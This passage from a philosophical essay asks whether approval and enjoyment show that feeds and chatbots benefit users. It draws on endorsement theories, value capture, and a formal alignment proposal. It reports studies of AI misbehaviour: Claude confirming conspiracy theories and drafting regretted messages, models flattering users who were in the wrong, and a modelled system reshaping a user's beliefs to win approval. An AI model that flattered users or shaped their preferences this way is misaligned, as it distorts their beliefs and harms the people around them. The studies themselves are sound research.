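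He also wants feeds to explain their choices. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman in London whose feed keeps showing her content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and pulls away from her relatives to resist becoming one. But the feed chose the content because of her neighbourhood. Farah reflects on her desires and acts on her values, but she is resisting a conservative tendency she may not have. An endorsement test can go wrong in the same way, because people can only approve or disapprove of the wants they think they have.

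### A standard for reliance on a chatbot

A chatbot can ask someone what she thinks of her habits more easily than a feed can. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes how the AI company wants its chatbot Claude to behave and is used in Claude's training. The company doesn't want Claude to encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's genuine interest, and it defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection."

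In one of the document's examples, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so it's fine for Claude to write it for her. The same help might not be fine if she has said she wants to become a better programmer. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. The company also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We go back to such friends because they add something to our lives, not from compulsion. In the psychologists' terms, Anthropic doesn't want people to want to use Claude more than they like using it.

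The standard depends on what a person would endorse, which Claude usually has to guess from what she has said, much as someone else has to imagine Railton's advisor. A stated goal, such as learning to program, makes the guess easier. Without one, Claude has less to go on, and it is guessing as a product whose commercial success matters to the company that trained it.

"Genuine interest" and what someone "would endorse on reflection" can also differ. Suppose a man lets Claude write every message to his brother. He has thought about it, likes the results, and doesn't want to go back to writing the messages himself. He endorses his reliance, but his relationship with his brother may be weakening. Anthropic seems to see the problem, since it also tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It says this wisdom treats flattery and encouraging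 isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. This amounts to a short objective list that limits what endorsement can justify. Anthropic warns, however, that its models may not always behave as the document describes.

### Asking Nadia three times

Suppose we ask Nadia three times to think carefully about her evenings. Before she installs the app, she says she wouldn't want to become someone who watches videos for two hours a night. Three months after installing it, she watches for two hours a night and wishes the videos had less of a hold on her. She sets a limit every Sunday and breaks it by Tuesday. A year after we first asked, she is glad of her evenings and has stopped setting limits. At first she rejects the desire, then she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and by the end she may resemble the willing one.

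Her answers are no, no and yes. Other activities produce other patterns:

| Before | During | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** | Running a marathon |
| **No** | **Yes** | **No** | Sending an angry email |
| **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | Getting a tattoo of a lover's name |
| **No** | **No** | **Yes** | Learning the piano as a reluctant child |

No single moment is always the right time to ask people whether they endorse what they are doing. A runner who hates the race at mile 20 is a poor judge of whether to run marathons, and the email writer is most certain while typing. The last answer often draws on more experience, which is why we trust the person with the tattoo. But Nadia's pattern matches that of her niece Maya, who didn't want piano lessons and now loves Bach. A test that relied only on the last answer would therefore vindicate the feed as well as the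 music teacher.

The versions of the test also treat her answers differently. On Dworkin's view, her evenings in the third month added nothing to her life because she didn't endorse them, but tonight's could. Sumner would accept today's answer if it is informed and autonomous. Thaler and Sunstein's standard gives one verdict if we consult her before she installs the app and the opposite verdict if we consult her now, and a designer can't determine which to use from the phrase "as judged by themselves". Railton's advisor might have told her a year ago not to develop the taste, but might tell her today to go on enjoying it, now that books feel slow to her.

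Asking at several points is still better than asking once at the end. If Nadia had said yes all three times, her defender would have a much better case. When her answers conflict, we can ask what changed her mind and whether her earlier self would have recognised it as a reason. A year ago, she might have reconsidered if someone had told her she would learn a great deal about the deep sea, but probably not if they had told her she would get used to it.

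## When the reflection has been shaped too

Nadia may have moved from no to yes because she kept her standards and found that the videos met them, or because the app changed her standards along with her habits. Suppose that a year ago she judged an evening by whether she would remember any of it a week later, and now she judges it by whether it relaxed her. Two hours of clips do badly by the old standard and well by the new one. She can reflect as long and as honestly as she likes and still approve, because she will be using the new standard.

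Philosophers raised this worry decades before feeds existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics of endorsement tests point out that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's judgements about her desires just as much as the desires themselves.

### Beth and the dean

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised an extreme case of this in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now loves working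 twelve-hour days, and when she reflects on her life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers.

A test of only a person's present state can't distinguish Ann from Beth. Beth is wholehearted and, unlike Frankfurt's willing addict, she would stop if she came to disapprove. Mele concluded that autonomy depends partly on a person's history. Ann used her own judgement to form her values, whereas the brainwashers instilled Beth's values by bypassing her judgement.

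Frankfurt rejected historical conditions like this one. As Talbert (2009) reports in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Frankfurt held that even a person whose mind others have invasively manipulated is responsible for what she does, provided she has the right attitudes towards the desires that move her. Talbert reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, using a version of the story in which Beth becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks it reasonable to blame her, because she knew that acting on her desire would injure an innocent person and still treated the desire as a good enough reason. That shows ill will, which her victim can resent regardless of where it came from.

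Even if Talbert is right about blame, the dean can't use Beth's approval to show that he did her a favour. Approval is evidence that a life is good for someone only if she would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that people left to themselves approve of a way of life 80 percent of the time when it is good for them and 20 percent of the time when it is bad. If we start out thinking that a life has a 50 percent chance of being good for someone, her approval should raise that to 80 percent. But Beth would have approved of whatever life the brainwashers chose for her, so her approval should leave the chance at 50 percent.

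Nadia is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the app makes her approve of her evenings 90 percent of the time when they are good for her and 60 percent of the time when they are bad. Her approval should then raise our confidence that they are good for her from 50 to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how shaping can weaken someone's testimony without making her life worse. Beth may even be better off, and a hedonist will say she is if she enjoys her new days more than her old ones.

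### Endorsement that has to be genuine

Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint makes a person's approval a condition of any benefit to her, not just evidence of one. A powerful enough persuader could meet that condition by manufacturing the endorsement, so Dworkin added that it must be genuine. It isn't genuine if somebody has hypnotised, brainwashed or frightened her into it. More generally, he thought a change doesn't improve her life if the means used to bring it about reduced her ability to weigh its merits.

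This proviso rules out Beth's approval and probably allows Maya's. Dworkin discussed children whose parents make them practise music. He thought they would very likely come to approve, and that those who never did would have lost little.

Nadia's case is harder to settle. If months of short clips have left her unable to follow a long train of thought, her approval fails the proviso. But the app could also change her verdict without impairing her reasoning. If most of the evenings she sees other people enjoying are spent on a sofa with a phone, she may reason well from a poor set of examples.

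In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that inhibit self-reflection. To apply this to Nadia, we could show her how the average video shrank from ten minutes to thirty seconds over her year with the app, and which notifications brought her back on nights when she had stopped early. She might like the videos and still be angry about how she came to like them, in which case her desire wouldn't be autonomous by Christman's test.

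Beth's case shows why Christman needs the extra conditions. When she learns what the dean did, she may think his methods drastic but be grateful for the results, since she now values philosophy above almost everything, including her old independence. Christman can reply that brainwashing inhibits self-reflection. But to apply that condition, we have to know which influences inhibit reflection and which inform it, and we can't rely on Beth's opinion for that.

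We could consult Beth as she was before the brainwashing, but parents, teachers and colleagues had shaped her too. If endorsement counts only when it comes from an unshaped standpoint, nobody's endorsement counts. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) calls it naive to think that values must come from some inner place with no social origin. He reports that he once tried to explain the harm of simplified values as a violation of autonomy, but that his argument didn't hold up against the literature on relational autonomy, in which philosophers, many of them feminists, study how relationships help make people self-governing.

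Some kinds of shaping may do more damage than others. Beth's upbringing gave her several values, and she could use one to question another. When work crowded out her friendships, she could notice that she minded and change her plans. The brainwashers removed the values she would have used to criticise the new ones. So we can ask whether an influence leaves someone able to correct it, without assuming that she was ever free of influence.

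### When a score takes over

A gadget can weaken this ability without erasing anything. Nguyen describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with her friends John and Shelley, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that John and Shelley never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

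He calls this *value capture*. It happens when someone has rich, subtle or half-formed values, her surroundings offer a simplified version of them, often a number, and she lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it. People can use a number without being captured by it. For example, someone who wants to feel less stiff after long days at a laptop can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. But if she keeps chasing the target after it starts to hurt her knees, she is no longer in charge of it.

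Captured people sometimes describe their values differently, as when someone who entered a career for joy comes to care only about money. Others describe their values as before but now use a number to judge whether they are living up to them, which Nguyen calls *application capture*. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding but judge each article by its citation count.

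Application capture is a particular problem for an endorsement test. Nguyen mentions the language app Duolingo, which awards points and levels. Many such apps also count a learner's *streak*, the number of days in a row he has practised. Suppose Tomás is learning Portuguese to talk to his wife's parents. At five to midnight he repeats the easiest lesson to save his streak. A fifteen-minute phone call to his mother-in-law would teach him more, but the app wouldn't count it. After a year he has a streak of 365 days and still can't follow her jokes. When asked to reflect, he says that talking to his family is what matters to him, and that his Portuguese is going brilliantly because he hasn't missed a day. He still has the right value, but he can no longer tell whether he is fulfilling it.

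Tomás may have wanted this effect. As Nguyen says, people buy such products because the scores will motivate them, and he doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which saves effort but gives people something that nobody designed for them in particular. *The Value of Value Capture*, a response to Nguyen, accepts that a step count can displace better measures of fitness, but argues that such games motivate people in large part because their values are simplified. If so, a designer who replaced the step count with a fuller account of health might remove what gets people to exercise.

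Nguyen illustrates the harm with his own rock climbing. He began by trying to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as most new climbers do, and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs that he could do with delicacy and control, and he flourished. He had tried out a goal, noticed how it felt to live by it, and changed it. Captured people stop making such adjustments. Since institutions design their metrics to count and compare large numbers of people, a metric may fit any particular person badly, even if he chose it knowing exactly how it worked.

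This suggests a better answer to the complaint that all values come from outside. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, but he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she valued in it. He started from her guidance and then developed his own taste. An influence like hers is easier to trust because it encourages revision.

Nguyen's remedy still relies on signals that a system can influence. He treats interest and engagement as signs that a value suits someone, and boredom as a sign that it doesn't. If short clips have made novels feel slow, Nadia will be bored when she reads and absorbed when she watches. She would then adjust her values towards the app by following those signals carefully.

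### A formula that asks the final self

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* is an attempt to write limits on this sort of influence into mathematics. Kanwal and Tran want an AI system to pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints on how it may change her. One of them is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole history of her dealings with the system, including what she wanted and believed at each step, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end, at time T. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

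D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D is her dissatisfaction with the history, judged by her final preferences. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. The tolerance ε is how much dissatisfaction is allowed. Kanwal and Tran use her final preferences because people often regret what they wanted in the moment and are later glad of things that felt like sacrifices at the time.

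The system helps to produce θ_T, so it can meet the constraint either by giving Nadia a year she won't regret or by turning her into someone who doesn't regret the year she had. Suppose ε is 2. By her standards of a year ago, her dissatisfaction with the year would be 8, but by today's it is 1, so the app passes. The dean would also pass, with a score of 0. A rival app that left her standards alone and improved its videos until her dissatisfaction was down to 3 would fail, though she would have preferred it at the start.

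In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system that maximised the final self's ratings converted Bob to conspiracy theories even when it had only one step to do it. Kanwal and Tran use the final self as a limit rather than a goal, which weakens the incentive, but conversion may still be the easiest way to stay within the limit. They mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would help if the period began before the person's standards changed. If it covered only the last month, it would add little, because the person's standards would be much the same throughout.

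They don't intend reflective endorsement to work alone, and a system must satisfy their other constraints as well.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's layers of preference, from passing urges up to lasting values. At each step, the system measures how much the layers disagree about what to do, and it adds up these disagreements over time. This constraint can make the problem worse. Nadia was in conflict while she craved clips but still thought them a waste. The conflict would end if she lost the craving or if she stopped thinking clips were a waste. Kanwal and Tran hope that people will resolve such conflicts by revising their lower goals to fit their higher commitments, but their formula measures only the size of the disagreement, so either change satisfies it. The brainwashers gave Beth high inner coherence by erasing her competing values.

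*Bounded influence* gives more protection. It compares a person's expected preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as the plain catalogue of videos. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must keep

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

A feed breaks the first limit more slowly than the dean, who breaks it overnight. Suppose Nadia's preferences drift 0.01 further from the baseline each week, with δ = 0.3 and B = 5. In week 31 the distance reaches 0.31, which exceeds δ, and in week 32 the running total reaches 5.28, which exceeds B. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits her distance from the baseline, so a slow drift can still exceed it.

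The formula would miss some changes because it compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to make Nadia love politics or loathe it, her *expected* preference may not move, even though she is certain to end up at an extreme. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is good. Five years of piano lessons moved Maya a long way from where she would otherwise have been, and a budget tight enough to stop the feed might also stop her teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor rather than minimal intervention. That is sensible, but whoever chooses the baseline then decides which kinds of shaping are acceptable.

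*Epistemic integrity* requires that the factual errors influencing a person's preferences not be expected to grow. It would forbid an app to persuade Nadia that her friends no longer want to see her. It wouldn't stop the app from changing how much she values friendship, because Kanwal and Tran restrict the constraint to facts and exclude moral disagreement. Beth may know everything about philosophy and its demands on her time. But if she believes she came to her values by herself, that belief is false and probably strengthens her approval, so the constraint might require somebody to tell her.

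The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. It might lead the app to recommend an occasional long film so that Nadia doesn't lose the ability to enjoy one. But the protection is strongest when her preferences are uncertain, conflicted or unstable, so it weakens once the app has made them simple and steady.

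The theory's usefulness therefore depends mostly on bounded influence. To apply it, designers have to measure preferences they can't observe directly and set limits that the theory doesn't specify. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices express normative commitments and that their list of constraints is only one possibility.

### Approval in real conversations

People ask chatbots whether they are in the right, which invites influence on their reflection more directly than using a feed does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those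 values.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of the patient's understanding of their own health. The potential for harm is there even if the doctor behaves perfectly. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from none to severe.

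Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. When conversations involved value judgements, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back when Claude told them that a partner was toxic or that they should leave.

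The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, roughly 720 of them, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Some accepted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, then ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. Most continued to hold their false beliefs. In another 0.018 percent, roughly 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, some saying it hadn't sounded like them.

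The researchers found no cases in which Claude had demonstrably distorted a user's value judgements. They caution that they could detect such distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose standards had changed completely would have nothing to report. So we would expect a count of zero whether chatbots never change people's standards or change them without leaving any regret.

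Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For every kind of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share than average, as did those that showed signs of distorted value judgements.

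The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases, and people who say they regret something tend to rate it badly. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more troubling, since these users were judging the conversation partly by what it had led them to believe. One likely reason for the difference is that a man who sends his ex-wife a scripted message soon sees how she reacts, whereas a man who believes that strangers are following him can treat every parked car as confirmation.

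The ratings are also limited because people who click a thumb may differ from those who don't, and they rate a whole conversation rather than a particular reply. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers saw the same pattern in every subject area, so topic doesn't seem to explain it, but they acknowledge that users may simply want to defer. The classifying model was within one severity level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, which leaves room for error when the cases are this rare. The study covers only Claude and treats each conversation separately, so it can't track changes in a person's standards over months.

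Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on people's preferences would make disempowering replies more common. A *preference model* predicts which replies people will favour, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. The researchers used one Claude model to write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then had another Claude model answer each of these 32 times, and used a standard preference model to select the best answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers in general, so on these prompts the preference model did little to encourage or correct the problem.

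### Four checks

If someone's approval may be a product of the system she is approving, we need evidence that depends less on her present judgement. We could tell her how the system influenced her, ask what her earlier self would have thought, have her spend time away from it, or compare her with something outside it. Here is how these checks would probably turn out for three people, of whom Maya is the one we wouldn't want to flag:

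| Check | Beth | Tomás | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Flags her only if she still minds being brainwashed | Misses him, since he knows how streaks work | Clears her |
| **Earlier self's view** | Flags her | Flags him, since he wanted to talk to his in-laws | Flags her wrongly |
| **Time away** | Misses her | Probably flags him once the streak has lapsed | Clears her if she misses the piano |
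| **Outside comparison** | Shows what changed, but not whether she is worse off | Flags him after one phone call | Clears her if people agree that playing Bach is worthwhile |

Disclosure works best on influences that depend on concealment. For example, Farah might stop pulling away from her relatives if she learned that her feed had chosen its content by neighbourhood. Disclosure works badly against a vivid number. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

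Consulting the earlier self's view is the surest way to detect the problem in Beth's case, because she had considered a life like Ann's and decided against it. But earlier selves can also be ignorant. For his first two decades, Nguyen thought exercise meant running on a treadmill to burn calories, and by that standard his graceful climbs would look like an inefficient workout. An earlier self's instructions can also remain after the reasons for them no longer apply, as Alice's might have if her health had improved. And some people have no earlier view. Nguyen discusses prospective law students who assume the "best" school is the one a magazine ranks highest, before they have worked out what they want from a legal education. A child who has had a feed since she was six may be in the same position.

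Time away can reveal which wants last only while the system keeps renewing them. In the screen-time experiment, for example, people seemed to want to use the apps less once they had cut back. But a break doesn't undo changes that last without the system. If Beth took a year's leave, she would spend it on philosophy, and a man whom a chatbot has convinced of a plot may believe in it just as firmly after a month offline. The first days of a break can also mislead, because someone who badly misses an app can't easily tell whether she is missing something good. She also has to get away from the influence, not just the product. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps.

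Outside comparison relies least on the person's own verdict. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, participants became more attached to the warm ones, but their health scores were no better. But the comparison has to be independent. Some of the Claude users with grandiose beliefs about themselves cited answers from other chatbots as further proof. Similarly, Nadia's friends aren't much of an independent check if they have spent the year using the same app.

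A comparison also needs a standard to judge by. A researcher who relies on wellbeing questionnaires asks everyone the same questions, and so may miss what matters to a particular person, as the step counter did. Even when the facts are clear, people can disagree about what they mean. Beth's old friends could list the articles she has gained and the dinners she has lost, but a hedonist would then ask which life she enjoys more, while a list theorist would ask how much the articles and the friendships were worth.

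Nadia can ask for disclosure, take a break or talk to a friend outside the app whenever she likes. But she can fully recover her earlier view only if she recorded it before she installed the app. If she relies on memory, she will reconstruct her old standards partly from her new ones, and she may decide she never much liked those evenings anyway.

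## From good for the user to right

Suppose Nadia did write down her view of such evenings before she installed the app. She rereads it, spends a month offline, talks to friends who have never used the app, and still concludes, correctly, that the app has made her life better. Her defender has then shown that the evenings are good for her, but the last two lines of the argument can still be false. Whether Nadia is right to spend her evenings this way depends partly on how they affect other people, and whether the designer was right to encourage them depends partly on how he treated her.

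### Enjoyment at other people's expense

Robertson, George and Johnson (2023), in *Building for Joy in the Digital World*, examine two Google frameworks that companies widely use to judge whether a product is pleasant to use. One is a satisfaction survey, and the other adds behavioural measures such as how many users return. Robertson and colleagues point out that a platform that lets people harass others may score highly with users who enjoy harassment. A hedonist could agree that an evening of trolling is good for the troll. It is still wrong because it harms the target, and the troll's ratings don't measure that harm.

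Ordinary use of social media can also harm people other than the user. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, compare some of these harms to passive smoking. They mention parents who scroll through Instagram when they should be looking after a child, and people who keep checking their phones over dinner with a partner.

Making others worse off isn't always wrong, though. When students join TikTok, they make it harder for others at their university to stay off it, but few people would say they owe it to those students not to join. Nadia's friends are in a similar position. Suppose she would get 10 points of enjoyment from an hour on a better version of the app and 9 from an hour with her friends, and each of her three friends would enjoy the evening one point less without her. If she chooses the app, she gains 1 point and they lose 3 in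 total. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's wellbeing equally, will say she should see her friends. Many other people think she may give her own evening some priority, unless she has promised to come.

### What likes teach people to post

A platform can also change how its users treat each other. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether likes and shares on Twitter taught people to express more moral outrage, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained software on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage. A tweet counted as outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

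The researchers then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines having a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. For each user, they compared how many likes and shares the user's outraged tweets received one day with how much outrage the user expressed the next. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

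When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2 to 3 percent more of it the next day. Someone who wrote ten outraged tweets a day would write about a quarter of a tweet more. Brady and colleagues call this effect small, but argue that it could add up over time and across a network. It was larger among users with a shorter history of tweeting and receiving feedback, perhaps because more experienced users had already learned what their followers liked.

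These data can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Some saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the others saw none. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes.

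In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as the experiment went on. In the second, each group earned more likes for the tone it had seen at the start, and people rewarded for neutral tweets learned to post those. People can therefore learn restraint from likes too. What they learn depends on what the audience rewards and how many people the platform lets see each post.

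People who had seen mostly outraged tweets were more likely to pick one on their first turn, before they had received any likes. Brady and colleagues also found that users of the real Twitter expressed more outrage if their networks were more ideologically extreme, even after accounting for the users' own ideology. But angrier people may also choose to follow more extreme accounts.

The experiments are an artificial test of what people post, because participants were trying to collect likes and chose between ready-made tweets. The researchers measured only expressions of outrage, not how angry anyone felt. In a separate survey of Twitter users, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had been when they tweeted, and asked others to judge this from the tweets. Readers consistently overestimated the outrage, which inflated their beliefs about hostility between groups. Someone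 who is mildly annoyed and enjoys the likes can therefore leave readers thinking that his whole side hates them.

Outrage can do good by moving people to act together against an injustice, and a calmer Twitter might have been a worse place to expose one. But a user who judges his tweets by their likes learns what his followers applaud, not whether the target deserved the attack. An undeserved attack can also do a lot of harm even if each reader loses little. If a tweet pleases its author for five minutes and spoils ten seconds for each of 10,000 readers, the readers lose nearly 28 hours in total.

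### Advice that takes your side

A chatbot can affect third parties when someone privately asks it for advice about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. They tested how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 percent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

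The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

To test what such answers do to people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in each of which Reddit had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-round chat with a flattering or an unflattering AI. Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales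 from 1 to 7. This table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with flattery:

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording** | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI** | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Live chat about a real conflict** | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

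Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Using a neutral tone or labeling the advice as coming from an AI did not make flattery less effective at changing people's view of the dispute.

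The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the alternative was disapproval. If people would have rated themselves 4 without any advice, a gap of 1.04 could mean that flattery raised them to 5.04, that disapproval lowered them to 2.96, or some of each. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read those as approval. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some people who didn't want to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, and models such as GPT-4o are no longer current.

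The imagined disputes are the better guide to whether flattery leads people to act wrongly, because in those disputes the participants were at fault by Reddit's standards. Suppose Nadia forgets a friend's birthday and a chatbot tells her that she was right to put herself first. She feels better, sleeps well and would recommend the chatbot. The conversation may have been good for her, but her friend still hasn't received an apology and had no chance to give the chatbot her side.

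### Wronged without being harmed

Nadia can have a complaint against the designer even if nobody is worse off. Suppose her app learns that she watches longest after difficult phone calls with her mother. It starts sending her a notification ten minutes after each call, and she usually opens it. She watches a film and cheers up, when she would otherwise have lain on the sofa feeling miserable. The notifications have made her better off, so they haven't harmed her. But many people would feel used if they discovered an app was doing this to them.

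The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum explain that reaction in *Online Manipulation* (2019) by distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades you gives you reasons openly and leaves you to weigh them. Someone who coerces you removes your acceptable alternatives, and you know it. Someone who manipulates you secretly influences your decision, typically by exploiting a weakness in how you make decisions, and you then act as though you had decided alone. On this account, manipulation wrongs people by interfering with their power to decide for themselves, which it can do even when they decide well.

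They think digital systems are well suited to manipulation. Companies collect data that reveal people's weaknesses and can adjust what each person sees from moment to moment. People also stop noticing familiar devices, as someone who wears glasses stops noticing the lenses. Nadia knows the app sends notifications, but not why they arrive when they do.

The account has difficulties because hiding an influence may be neither necessary nor enough for manipulation. A friend who sighs loudly until you agree to drive him to the airport is manipulating you, even though you can see him doing it. A café that plays slow music so that customers linger is using a hidden influence, but hardly anyone would feel wronged by it.

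It may also be unclear who is manipulating Nadia. Perhaps nobody at the company knows about the phone calls, because the software found the pattern by itself. But a sales manager who tells his staff to close deals by any means, and never listens in, bears some responsibility for what they tell customers. Similarly, designers who reward a system for holding people's attention have a reason to check how it does so.

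Claire Benn and Seth Lazar doubt that manipulation of individuals explains most of what is wrong with such systems. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), they consider objections to using AI and personal data to target people and change their behaviour, based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation. They find each objection stronger when it concerns how a society distributes power than when it concerns how one party treats an individual.

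Suppose a change to a feed raises each user's chance of opening it tonight from 50 to 51 percent. No user can plausibly say that the company took control of her decision, but if the feed has 100 million users, about a million more will open it. The company can reliably change how many people open the feed without having much power over any one of them. Benn and Lazar think the underlying problem is legitimacy, meaning whether those who hold this power have any right to it.

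Their view fits the Twitter study, where the effect on each user was slight, better than it fits Nadia's phone calls. Both complaints can be sound, because a company might wrong a few people by exploiting their loneliness and also hold more power over everyone else than it should.

### Does later gratitude excuse manipulation?

Suppose the designer confesses, and Nadia says she is grateful because the octopuses got her through a bad winter. He might take her gratitude as proof that he did nothing wrong.

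Being grateful for a result is different from having consented to the method. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will has wronged her, even if the operation saves her life and she later thanks him. Her gratitude may lead her to forgive him, but forgiving him makes sense only if he did wrong. Her consent would have prevented the wrong only if she had given it before he operated.

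The designer was also relying on luck. If he secretly exploits the loneliness of 1,000 people and 900 are grateful afterwards, he has treated the other 100 the same way. If his treatment of the 100 was wrong, it is hard to see how gratitude could make the same treatment of the 900 right. If the app has changed the standards by which users judge it, their gratitude may be another of its effects, as Beth's gratitude to her dean was.

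People sometimes deceive each other innocently. Friends who plan a surprise party lie about their plans for Saturday, and the guest of honour is usually pleased. They can defend the lie because they already knew that she likes parties and wouldn't mind a lie they would reveal within days. Her pleasure confirms that they judged her correctly. A designer could make the same defence if the wants Nadia had before he influenced her gave him good evidence that she would welcome notifications after difficult calls. But unlike the friends, he could have asked her without spoiling anything.

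### Who may overrule Nadia?

One objection to these doubts about enjoyment and approval is that if Nadia's own verdict doesn't settle whether her evenings are good, someone else might claim to know better and act on it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against such interference. He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill allowed others to reason or plead with the person, but not to compel him.

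Mill had several arguments for this. People usually care most about their own lives and know most about their own circumstances. When the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. People also develop judgement by using it, so if others always correct someone's choices, that person may never learn to choose well. And society learns which ways of living are good partly by letting people try them.

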